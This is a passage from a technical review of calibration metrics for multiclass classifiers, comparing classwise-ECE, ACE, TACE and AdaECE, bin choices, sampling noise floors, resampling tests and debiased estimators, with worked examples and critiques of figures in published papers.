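Both papers also suggest that the difference disappears with two classes. That is true of classwise and full calibration, since one probability then determines the other, but not of global calibration. The two-disease example, in which the model's 60% predictions are right for 20% of one kind of patient and all of the other, has only two classes, yet its global ECE is 0 and its classwise-ECE is 0.4.

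A model can even satisfy the global, top-label and classwise conditions all at once and still be wrong about every case. Suppose that four kinds of case are equally common and that the model always predicts A:

| Probabilities for A, B, C | True frequencies of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 |

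The probabilities for A are all correct. When the model gives B a probability of 0.3, B's true frequency is 0.4 in half of those cases and 0.2 in the other half, which averages to 0.3. The other values for B and C average out the same way. Global, top-label and classwise ECE are therefore all 0, yet the probabilities for B and C are off by ten points in every case. In the third row, the model gives B and C equal probabilities, although C is three times as common.

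### Why nobody measures full calibration directly

In principle, the binning method extends to whole lists of probabilities, with one bin for each combination of values, but the number of bins grows quickly with the number of classes. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible lists for three classes and 92,378 for ten. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so most of the bins would be empty and most of the others would hold a single image. Posocco and Bonnefoy report that researchers almost never measure calibration over the whole list, for computational reasons.

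Barbera and colleagues try to get around this by grouping cases whose inputs have similar neural network representations, instead of cases with similar predicted probabilities. They call a model locally calibrated if its probabilities for each input are close to the class frequencies among similar inputs. They prove that, with enough data and under certain regularity conditions, local calibration bounds the full calibration error. However, local calibration depends on how one measures similarity and how wide a neighbourhood one takes. They also show that, apart from sampling error, a high score on any of the binned measures implies poor local calibration. Errors within a bin can cancel, so a model with poor local calibration can still have a low score.

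Proper scoring rules partly solve this problem. The calibration loss in the Brier score compares the whole list of probabilities with the true frequencies, so it includes errors like those in the four-row example. Replacing the model's probabilities there with the true frequencies would lower the expected Brier score by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. But on real data nobody knows the true frequencies, and we can't tell from the total score how much of it a correction could remove.

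### A network that is calibrated overall but not by class

The wide ResNet that Kull and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 shows how far global and classwise calibration can diverge in practice. Its errors for classes 2 and 4 ran in opposite directions. Temperature scaling reduced its global ECE from 0.045 to 0.008. To test whether chance could explain the remaining error, they simulated 10,000 sets of labels from the network's own probabilities. Of these, 170 gave a higher ECE than the real labels did, a p-value of 0.017, so the test rejects global calibration at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. For classwise-ECE the p-value was below 0.0001, so the test rejects classwise calibration at both levels.

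The same pattern appears across their other networks. After temperature scaling, the tests rejected global calibration at the 1% level for seven of fifteen networks and classwise calibration for twelve. With 10,000 or more test images, however, even a small calibration error can be statistically significant.

The paper's sentence about class 2 contradicts itself and needs correcting before anyone quotes it. It states that the network overestimates the class, but then that the predicted probabilities are smaller than the observed frequencies, which would be underestimation. The paper twice describes class 4 as underestimated and contrasts it with class 2, so the network most likely overestimated class 2, and the mistake is in the comparison of probabilities with frequencies.

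The text gives the network a classwise-ECE of 0.1857 after temperature scaling and 0.1795 after Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that can treat classes differently. It calls the difference small. But these numbers match the row for the CIFAR-100 version of the network in the paper's results. The CIFAR-10 row has 0.048 and 0.029, a reduction of 38%. The p-values in the text do match the CIFAR-10 row, so the passage seems to combine results from two networks.

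### The average and the worst class

An average over classes can hide one badly calibrated class among many well-calibrated ones. In the 1,000-image example, the average is 0.02, but class A's error is 0.03. With a hundred classes, the difference can be far larger. A report should therefore give the highest class error and, where space allows, the full list. If there are a hundred classes, it can include reliability diagrams for the worst few.

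Classwise-ECE gives all classes equal weight, but rare classes still contribute little because each calibration gap is weighted by the share of all test cases it affects. In the earlier example, a model predicts a class 1% of the time with a confidence 40 points too high, say 0.8 instead of 0.4. That gap adds 0.004 to the class's error and, with ten classes, 0.0004 to classwise-ECE. Even when class errors are listed separately, they should be read alongside the class sizes.

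Some authors instead report the largest gap in any single bin. In the example with 30 cases, it is 0.48, from the bin between 0.6 and 0.8. This measure is fragile because a bin with one case can produce a large gap. Kull and colleagues recalibrated a network for reading house numbers in several ways. Two of the versions had almost the same global ECE, 0.0060 and 0.0061, but their largest bin gaps were 0.80 and 0.18. With a global ECE of 0.0060, a bin with a gap of 0.80 can hold at most 0.75% of the test cases. The highest class error is steadier because it adds up all the bins for a class.

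### Means and sums

The formula for classwise-ECE divides by the number of classes, K, but some published scores appear to omit this step. Scores can be checked against an upper bound of 2/K. In any bin, the gap between frequency and average probability is at most their sum, so the error of a class is at most its frequency in the test set plus the average probability the model gives it. Over all classes, the frequencies add up to 1 and so do the average probabilities. The class errors therefore add up to at most 2, and their mean is at most 2/K.

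With a hundred classes, the mean per-class calibration error cannot exceed 0.02, but Kull and colleagues report 0.42 for their wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 before recalibration. For ImageNet, with a thousand classes, the limit is 0.002, but *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.318 for a 152-layer ResNet. Both papers give a formula that divides by K, the number of classes, so the reported values must instead be sums over the classes.

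Gupta and Ramdas do print means, multiplied by 100 to make them readable. All three conventions can be compared on a 110-layer ResNet after temperature scaling:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kull and colleagues, as printed | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| The same, divided by the number of classes | 0.0043 | 0.0020 |
| Gupta and Ramdas, as printed | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| The same, divided by 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0023 |

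The reported values differ by a factor of about 12 on one dataset and are nearly equal on the other. After conversion, they agree well on both, given that the two groups trained their networks with different losses.

The convention doesn't affect a comparison of methods on the same dataset, since every score changes by the same factor, but it can reverse a comparison between datasets. By the sums, the 110-layer ResNet is almost five times worse calibrated on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but by the means it is about twice as well calibrated. The mean tends to fall as classes are added because each class receives a smaller share of the probability. With a hundred classes, a mean of 0.002 is a tenth of the highest possible value. The wide ResNet's sum of 0.048 on CIFAR-10 is a mean of 0.0048 per class, about half a percentage point, so the error that the test clearly detected was small on average.

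### Lowering the score by flattening the predictions

Rahimi and colleagues brought classwise-ECE close to zero without improving the predictions. They divided all the logits by 1,000, which is temperature scaling with a very high temperature. With K classes, this makes every probability very close to 1/K. On a test set with equally common classes, the frequency of each class is also 1/K. All the cases fall into the same bin, where the average probability matches the frequency, so the error is close to zero.

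For the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, this trick lowered the score, summed over classes, from 0.095 to 0.0013. The best real recalibration method in the comparison reached only 0.029. The trick lowered the score for 13 of the 14 networks and beat all the real methods for 12. The score rose only for the house-number network, from 0.019 to 0.331. The ten digits are not equally common in house numbers, so a probability of 0.1 for each is wrong.

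Flattening is harder to notice than the constant model that always gives the overall class proportions. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so the network's accuracy stays at 94%, and reporting accuracy beside classwise-ECE would not expose the problem. Global ECE would expose it, because a confidence of 0.1 with an accuracy of 0.94 gives an error of 0.84. A proper scoring rule such as log-loss would also expose it, since log-loss rises from 0.38 to about 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten.

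Rahimi and colleagues worry that researchers who aim for a low classwise-ECE will adopt methods that mostly make predictions less certain, so they recommend always reporting log-loss or the Brier score with it. They blame the weakness on fixed-width bins, which allow all the cases to fall into one. If each bin held an equal number of cases, flattened predictions would not get a low classwise-ECE. The images with the highest probabilities for "cat" would still mostly be cats, so the top bin would have an average probability of about 0.1 but a frequency of cats close to 1.

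## Adaptive calibration error and the choice of bins

All the scores so far use bins of equal width, which work well when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But most of a deep network's probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) is a per-class score that instead gives each bin the same number of predictions.

### Where the probabilities lie

Nixon and colleagues plotted the probabilities a network gave on 12,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in ten classes. The vast majority of these probabilities were very near 0 or 1. The probabilities from the ResNet-50 that Gupta and Ramdas examined also clustered near 1.

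Equal-width bins are too coarse where predictions crowd together. A bin from 0.9 to 1 groups predictions of 0.91 with predictions of 0.999, although those at 0.91 should be wrong 90 times in a thousand and those at 0.999 only once. Bins in the middle of the range hold few predictions, so their frequencies are unreliable. Nixon and colleagues observe that with the usual 10 to 20 bins, one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE.

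Per-class scores have the same problem at the other end of the range. With a hundred classes, a bin from 0 to 0.1 holds nearly all the test cases.

### How ACE works

ACE takes the classes one at a time. For class k:

1. Collect the probability of class k for all n test cases, whatever class the model predicted.
2. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest.
3. Cut the sorted list into R ranges of n/R cases each.
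4. In each range, take the gap between the average probability and the fraction of cases that belong to class k.

The score is the average gap over all ranges and classes:

ACE = (1/(K·R)) Σₖ Σᵣ |freqₖᵣ − probₖᵣ|

Here freqₖᵣ and probₖᵣ are the frequency and average probability of class k in range r. The formula needs no weights, because each range holds the same share of the cases. ACE is therefore the same calculation as classwise-ECE with different bin edges.

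Suppose a test set has twelve images, and a model gives them these probabilities for "toad": 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.97. Four of the images show toads, those at 0.15, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.97. With three ranges, the calculation for this class is:

| Range | Probabilities | Average | Toads | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.02 |
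| 2 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.83 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The average gap is 0.067. Five bins of equal width give a different picture (a probability on an edge goes into the higher bin):

| Bin | Images | Average | Frequency | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 7 | 0.054 | 0.143 | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.025 |
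| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.907 | 1 | 0.093 | 0.023 |

The error is now 0.15, and half of it comes from two bins that hold one image each. A single image at 0.60 that is not a toad gives almost no evidence about calibration, but it adds 0.05 to the error.

Equal-count bins still require choosing the number of bins. On the same twelve images, the error is 0.038 with two bins, 0.067 with three, 0.047 with four and 0.105 with six. It rises to 0.188 with twelve bins of one image each, where the score only measures how far each probability lies from an outcome of 0 or 1. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then get a high score.

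Nixon and colleagues calculated the calibration error of each class separately for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that it varied from class to class, which a score for the top prediction alone cannot easily show. Some of the variation must be chance, since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class.

### Thresholded ACE

With many classes, most of the ranges in ACE hold tiny probabilities. On CIFAR-100, each of fifteen ranges for a given class would hold about 667 of the 10,000 test images, but only 100 images belong to that class. Fourteen of the ranges would therefore consist mainly of images to which the network gave a near-zero probability of being in the class. The gaps in these ranges are close to zero, so including them in the average lowers the score.

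Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) drops every probability below a small value, such as 0.01 or 0.001, before forming the ranges. In the toad example, a threshold of 0.03 removes the three lowest probabilities. The remaining nine form three ranges with gaps of 0.063, 0.017 and 0.093, and the error falls from 0.067 to 0.058. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, reports that the inventors of the two scores recommend ACE in general and TACE when there are more than 100 classes.

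Recalibrating a model changes which probabilities exceed the threshold, so the scores before and after recalibration cover different sets of predictions. Raising the temperature, for instance, lifts many small probabilities above 0.01. The threshold can also hide important errors. If a model gives patients a 0.005 probability of having a rare disease, but 5% of them have it, TACE leaves out the error. Nixon and colleagues themselves note that the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 may matter much more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301.

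At the other extreme, a threshold can leave almost nothing to measure. When TACE was calculated on the training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the lowest range often started at 0.99 or higher because the network had fitted every image.

### ACE is not AdaECE

Equal-count bins also work for the pooled score. Adaptive ECE (AdaECE) sorts the confidences of all predictions into bins of equal count and then applies the ordinary ECE formula. It uses only the highest probability from each prediction and does not separate the classes. *Socrates Loss* defines AdaECE this way and lists classwise-ECE as a separate measure.

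Papers often confuse the per-class and pooled scores. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) gives ACE in its per-class form, but *h-calibration* (2025) lists it among the top-label metrics. Lane describes ACE as a score over all classes but also calls it "equal-mass ECE", which usually means the pooled score.

*Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization* (Wang and Golebiowski, 2023) gives the per-class formula for ACE in its appendix, but its ACE results do not match that formula. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it reports an ACE of 8.347%, almost equal to the ECE of 8.380%, and a classwise-ECE of 0.233%. The upper bound of 2/K on classwise-ECE, which is 2% for CIFAR-100, also holds with equal-count bins, so the ACE column must contain a different metric, most likely AdaECE.

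A low AdaECE does not show that each class is well calibrated. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the model is overconfident about A and underconfident about B, with every prediction at a confidence of 0.8. Moving the bin edges cannot separate these predictions, so AdaECE is 0, just like global ECE, as long as equal confidences stay in one bin.

Equal confidences also cause a practical problem. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined language models that state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and tend to repeat a few values. It scored the same answers and confidences on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with ten equal-width bins and then with ten equal-count bins. Changing only the bins changed pooled ECE by as much as 0.037.

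### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Splitting predictions by class stops errors in different classes from cancelling, but errors can still cancel between predictions of the same class that share a bin. Nixon and colleagues show an extreme case in a short piece of code. A two-class model makes 1,000 predictions, all for the first class. It is wrong on 450, all with confidence 0.52, and right on 550, all with confidence 0.58. With ten equal-width bins, all the predictions fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003.

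The model's confidence is off by 0.52 on the first group and 0.42 on the second, a weighted average of 0.465. Separating the classes does not reveal this error. The model always predicts the same class, so top-label ECE is also 0.003. Classwise-ECE is 0.003 too, because the probabilities for the second class, 0.48 and 0.42, also share a bin.

The error shows up only with narrower bins. Twenty equal-width bins put an edge at 0.55, which gives an ECE of 0.465. Equal-count ranges adapt to the crowding, and two of them give a score of 0.423, which is slightly lower because 50 of the correct predictions fall in the lower range with the wrong ones. A real network is unlikely to go from always wrong to always right between 0.52 and 0.58, but the same cancellation happens on a smaller scale whenever a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident predictions.

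Equal-count bins are narrow where predictions are dense and wide where they are sparse, and the wide bins can also make cancellation worse. In the ResNet-50 from Gupta and Ramdas, only about 800 of the 10,000 confidences were below 0.9. With fifteen equal-count bins of about 667 images each, the lowest bin would contain five sixths of those 800. Overconfidence at 0.5 and underconfidence at 0.8 would then cancel, although equal-width bins would keep them separate.

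Nixon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They suggest that in sparse regions it may be better to compare only predictions that are close together, even if the estimate is noisier. Using very many bins has a similar effect, but it makes the estimate noisier everywhere and the result harder to interpret. Lane mentions a compromise between the two kinds of bins, in which every bin has about the same area.

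### How the score decides which method wins

Nixon and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by comparing eight ways to recalibrate a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They scored each method with 32 metrics, one for every combination of five choices: equal-width or equal-count bins, the highest probability or all of them, classes pooled or separate, a threshold of 0.01 or none, and absolute or squared gaps. The next table ranks the methods under five of these metrics, where 1 is best.

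| Method | Global ECE | AdaECE | Classwise-ECE | ACE | TACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to ECE | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Matrix scaling | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Neural network scaling | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Histogram binning, bootstrap version | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
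| Histogram binning, each class separately | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Vector scaling is like matrix scaling but fits only one weight per class. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to the probabilities, and histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin.

Temperature scaling came first under only four of the 32 metrics, and all four used equal-width bins on the pooled confidences. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one metric. If a paper reports a single calibration score, its results may therefore reflect the choice of metric as much as the quality of the method.

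The AdaECE and ACE rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of exactly zero. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) Isotonic regression came second under AdaECE and last under ACE. ACE and classwise-ECE gave the same ranking except that they swapped two versions of temperature scaling. Measuring every class affected the ranking far more here than the shape of the bins did. The threshold in TACE also had a large effect, moving isotonic regression from last place under ACE to third.

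Nixon and colleagues also checked whether each metric's ranking of the methods survived a change in the number of bins. They calculated the scores with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and compared the rankings. The mean rank correlation was 0.59 for metrics with equal-count bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. It was 0.55 for metrics that separate the classes and 0.41 for those that pool them. On this basis they recommend equal-count bins. (The formula they print for the rank correlation must contain a slip, because with eight methods it cannot give a value below 0.62. They probably used the standard version, which squares the differences in rank.)

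This is useful evidence about stability, but a stable metric can still be wrong. For example, a score that always ranked the methods alphabetically would have a correlation of 1. The experiment also used one network on one dataset, and absolute gaps did better than squared ones in the same test, 0.54 to 0.43, although the paper recommends squared gaps.

Equal-count bins did less well in their other tests. They trained ten models of one architecture on each of three datasets and measured how well metrics agreed about which models were best calibrated. Metrics with equal-width bins agreed more closely than those with equal-count bins on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, agreement was 0.58 with equal-width bins and 0.51 with equal-count bins.

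In another experiment, they chose the temperature to minimise each metric in turn and then measured global ECE. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.0097 after tuning on equal-width metrics and 0.0175 after tuning on equal-count ones. On ImageNet the averages were 0.032 and 0.048. Global ECE also uses equal-width bins, so models tuned on equal-width metrics score better on it. These results therefore can't show which tuning gave the better probabilities.

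### A benchmark on which ACE disagrees

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics on a much larger scale, using 117,702 trained networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection built for comparing architectures. The networks cover 6,466 distinct designs that differ in their connections and 32,768 that differ in their width, each trained on three datasets. One of the datasets, ImageNet16-120, consists of images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

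Tao and colleagues ranked every network by global ECE, AdaECE, classwise-ECE, the classwise score with equal-count bins (the same measure as ACE) and several measures that use no bins, then compared the rankings. Most metrics largely agreed. Classwise-ECE agreed less with the rest, and ACE correlated negatively with the other widely used metrics on ImageNet16-120. They concluded that ACE may not be a reliable measure of calibration.

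A similar pattern appeared in eleven vision transformers, which have a different design from the other networks, and in networks trained on CIFAR-100 with three different losses. In seven large models pretrained on web images and tested on the full ImageNet, ACE also correlated more weakly with the other metrics than they did with each other. AdaECE also uses equal-count bins but did not show this weaker correlation, so equal-count bins alone cannot be the cause.

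They hypothesize that equal-count binning can produce one bin that covers a broad range of uncertain predictions, and that the score then gives more weight to small errors in the low probabilities than to errors in the high ones. This fits their finding that the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images.

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) can be close to 0 for a class even when the network's predictions of that class are overconfident. ImageNet16-120 has 3,000 test images, or about 25 per class. With fifteen ranges, each range holds 200 images, so all 25 images of a class can fall into the top range with 175 others. Suppose a network predicts "toad" for 25 images with confidence 0.9, but only 12 of them show toads, an accuracy of 0.48. The other 13 toads are among the next 175 images, which have an average toad probability of about 0.014. The probabilities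 in the top range then add up to 22.5 + 2.5 = 25, which is the number of toads, so the gap between average probability and toad frequency is 0. The remaining ranges contain no toads and only tiny probabilities, so the ACE for this class is close to 0.

Classwise-ECE with ten equal-width bins would detect the error. The predicted probabilities overstate the number of toads by 10.5 in the top bin and understate it by 10.5 in the lowest, which gives this class an error of 21/3,000, or 0.007. That is large for this score, since the mean over 120 classes cannot exceed 0.017. ACE would also detect most of the error with a hundred ranges of 30 images, because the top range would then contain little besides the 25 toad predictions. So ACE needs ranges no larger than the classes, which is hard when there are many classes and the test set is small.

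The disagreement still does not prove that ACE is wrong. Global ECE, AdaECE and most of the bin-free measures cover only the predicted class, so they can be expected to agree with one another. A score that covers all the probabilities measures something else and could disagree with them for good reason. A negative correlation is harder to explain this way, because a network that is overconfident in its predictions usually has errors in its per-class probabilities too.

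### Comparing scores with a known error

Testing whether an estimate of calibration error is correct requires data for which the true error is known. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated such data in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They took the outputs of ten networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and fitted two smooth curves to each set, one for how often each confidence occurs and one for the accuracy at each confidence. They calculated the exact calibration error from these curves, then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the same curves and compared the average estimate on these sets with the exact value.

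Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins came closer to the true error than equal-width bins for all three binned scores they tried. The advantage was larger on the two CIFAR datasets, where confidences crowd near 1, than on ImageNet, where confidences spread more widely. Their explanation is that equal-width binning puts most predictions in the top bin and leaves too few in the lower bins for a good estimate.

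This simulation is the best evidence for equal-count bins, but it applies to AdaECE and not to ACE, because it covers only the confidence in the predicted class and does not separate the classes. A per-class version would have to reproduce the large number of tiny probabilities that distort ACE when there are many classes. Nixon and colleagues also point out that, even when the truth is known, one score may be more accurate for some classes and probabilities and less accurate for others.

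### How many bins

The simulations by Roelofs and colleagues also show that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the size of the test set. Their sweep method starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It relies on the assumption that a more confident prediction is at least as likely to be correct as a less confident one.

To test whether this matters in practice, they used each score to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten networks. The sweep with equal-count bins identified the best method for seven networks, and ordinary ECE with fifteen equal-width bins did so for three. They determined the best method from fitted curves that always rise. The sweep also assumes a rising curve, so the comparison may favor it.

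The usual 10 to 20 bins are fairly reasonable for pooled scores. Lane cites a study that chose the number by cross-validation, testing each option on data held out from the fit, and arrived at 14 bins for 5,000 predictions. Some measures avoid bins. Smooth ECE, for example, takes a weighted average over nearby confidences, so a small change in one prediction cannot move it across a bin edge and make the score jump. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) recommends smooth ECE because it sets the width of the neighbourhood by a fixed rule, which makes scores easy to compare across models.

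The number of bins matters most after recalibration, when little error remains. In the benchmark by Tao and colleagues, the ECE of temperature-scaled networks roughly doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, and the rankings of networks under these two settings were almost unrelated. They advise comparing recalibrated networks at several numbers of bins.

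## Small classes, many classes and sampling noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error above zero on a finite test set, because its accuracy in any bin differs a little from its confidence by chance. This error is called the noise floor. Dividing the test set by class leaves fewer cases in each bin and raises the noise floor, so even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high per-class calibration error.

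### The size of the noise floor

Suppose a calibrated model makes n predictions, all with confidence p. Each is correct with probability p, so the accuracy varies around p with standard deviation

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Calibration scores use the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence. If the accuracy follows a normal distribution centred on p, the average absolute gap is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The expected gap is therefore

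E|accuracy − p| ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/(πn)).

| Confidence | 25 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 25,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The approximation is good even for small bins. For 25 cases at confidence 0.8, the exact binomial value is 0.063.

Averaging over classes doesn't remove this error. If a calibrated model predicts each of 1,000 classes 25 times on 25,000 test images, always with confidence 0.8, it might by luck get 22 right for one class and 17 for another. Because the average uses absolute gaps, which can't cancel, it is the same 0.064 over 1,000 classes as for one class. Global ECE on the same predictions would be about 0.002, because pooling the classes lets the signed gaps nearly cancel. If N cases fall evenly into B bins, counted over all classes, the noise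 floor is about √(2p(1 − p)B/(πN)), so quadrupling the number of bins doubles it.

The noise floor also depends on how confident the model is. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an extreme example with two equally common classes that a perfect model can always tell apart. The perfect model and a model that always answers 50–50 are both calibrated, but on a single test case the perfect model has a measured calibration error of 0 and the 50–50 model always has one of 0.5. They therefore argue that comparing two models by raw ECE alone is unjustified.

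### Small classes and the worst class

If two classes are equally well calibrated and one has ten times as many test cases, chance produces a calibration gap about three times as large in the smaller one. Sorting classes by calibration error therefore tends to put the rare ones at the top. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, raise the same concern about medical studies that compare calibration between patient groups to test fairness. In one such comparison, the largest ethnic group was more than ten times the size of the smallest. A higher measured error in the small group may be real, since the model probably had fewer such patients to learn from, but the raw score cannot separate a real difference from the effect of group size.

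Sampling noise affects the error of the worst class most. In the example with 1,000 calibrated classes, each class has a probability of 0.0015 of having 13 or fewer of its 25 predictions correct, so this will probably happen to one or two classes. The worst class would then have an apparent gap of at least 0.28 even though every class is calibrated. A report of the highest class error should therefore include the highest error expected by chance if every class were calibrated, given the same class sizes.

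### ImageNet

A test set of 25,000 ImageNet images leaves about 25 predictions per class, and spreading them over fifteen bins makes the noise much worse than 0.064. If the network is calibrated, a bin with a single prediction at confidence p has an expected gap of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 at a confidence of 0.8 and 0.5 at 0.5. Suppose a calibrated network gives 15 of a class's 25 predictions a confidence near 0.98, and the other ten each fall in a separate bin, at confidences from 0.3 to 0.9. The expected error for the class is then about 0.18. Chance could therefore account for much of the rise in error that Nixon and colleagues saw when they separated the classes on ImageNet.

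Classwise-ECE scores each class's probability on every test image, so each class has plenty of cases, but nearly all of them are in the lowest bin. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* gives the example of an accurate classifier, for which about 25 images get a high probability for any given class and the other 24,975 get a probability close to zero. The lowest bin therefore has 999 times the weight of the highest. If the network is overconfident by 20 points on the 25 images in the top bin, this adds 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 to the class's error. The error increases by the same amount if the other images get an average probability of 0.0004 when the true frequency is 0.0002. Most users would consider the 20-point error serious and would never notice the other.

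Classwise-ECE also has a high noise floor on ImageNet. Suppose a class has 25 predictions at 0.8, of which 20 should be correct, and five more images among the 24,975 with low probabilities. Chance moves each count by about 1.6 to 1.8 images on average, which gives an error of about 0.00013 for the class, while the mean over 1,000 classes cannot exceed 0.002. Many papers report the sum over classes instead, for which the noise is about 0.13, compared with the 0.318 that Rahimi and colleagues reported for a 152-layer ResNet.

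### Growth with the number of classes

Widmann and colleagues simulated a calibrated model by drawing random probability vectors and then drawing each label from its own vector. They generated 10,000 test sets of 250 predictions for each setting. The binned ECE, calculated over the whole probability vector, grew with the number of classes and reached high values even though the model had no calibration error. Bins over whole vectors become sparse faster than bins over one class's probability, so this is a harsher case than classwise-ECE, but sparse bins cause the problem in both.

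The kernel calibration error doesn't use bins and avoids most of these problems. For each pair of test cases, it subtracts the probability vector from the outcome in each case and multiplies the two differences, giving the product more weight if the predictions are similar. When a model is miscalibrated, similar predictions tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the products are positive on average, whereas for a calibrated model they average to zero. Pairing a case with itself always gives a positive product, so leaving out those pairs removes the upward bias. The score has no natural unit, and a value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the probabilities are off by one percentage point. It is therefore more useful for testing whether a model is calibrated than for describing how miscalibrated it is.

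### The resampling test

A simple way to find the noise floor for a particular model and test set is to simulate it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a method from weather forecasting called consistency resampling:

1. Compute the calibration score on the real test set.
2. Draw a new set of predictions of the same size from the model's predictions, with replacement.
3. For each prediction, draw a label at random from the model's own probabilities. The simulated labels match the probabilities by construction.
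4. Compute the same score, with the same binning method, on the simulated set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000.

The average of the simulated scores is the noise floor. The share of simulated scores at or above the real one is a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is calibrated.

Suppose a network predicts "toad" 25 times with confidence 0.8 and is right 16 times. The gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.16. A calibrated model would have a gap at least that large in about 7% of simulations, so a test at the 5% level would not reject calibration.

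The same simulations can give each bin of a reliability diagram a consistency bar, which marks the range where the bin's gap would usually fall if the model were calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues drew these bars from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 1,000 simulations. Their diagrams for a LeNet on CIFAR-10 gave no reason to reject calibration.

The p-value and the ECE can rank models differently because the models' noise floors differ, so a model with a higher ECE may pass the test while one with a lower ECE fails. In the simulations by Widmann and colleagues, the test rejected the calibrated model more often than the significance level allows, and it became less reliable as the number of classes grew. Testing every class separately adds false alarms. With 1,000 calibrated classes and a 5% level, about 50 would fail by chance.

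### Debiased estimators

If a score uses squared gaps, the average effect of noise has a simple form, and it is possible to subtract it. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the accuracy:

E[(accuracy − confidence)²] = (true gap)² + σ².

The debiased estimator, also from weather forecasting, estimates the variance from the data and takes it away:

(accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/(n − 1).

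For the class with 16 of 25 predictions right, this is 0.0256 − 0.0096 = 0.0160. A class with 20 right gets 0 − 0.0067 = −0.0067. The method works because, over many calibrated classes, the negative values cancel the positive ones and the average is close to zero.

Suppose the true accuracy is either 0.75 or 0.85 in each of 1,000 classes, and the network predicts each class 25 times with confidence 0.8. The average debiased score is then about 0.0025, the square of 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.0004. So 25 predictions per class are enough to show that the classes are typically off by five percentage points, but far too few to show which classes are overconfident. Setting each class's negative score to zero would reintroduce the bias, so any such cut-off should be applied after averaging.

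Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the number of test cases needed to estimate calibration error grows in proportion to the number of bins for the ordinary estimate, but in proportion to its square root for the debiased estimate. With a hundred times as many bins, the ordinary estimate needs about a hundred times as many cases and the debiased estimate about ten times as many.

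Binning can also bias the score downwards, because errors of opposite sign cancel inside wide bins. Debiasing does not correct this. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated a VGG16 network and measured its error on 25,000 ImageNet images. With 15 bins they measured an error of about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice as high. Finer bins hold fewer cases, though, so they need the noise correction more.

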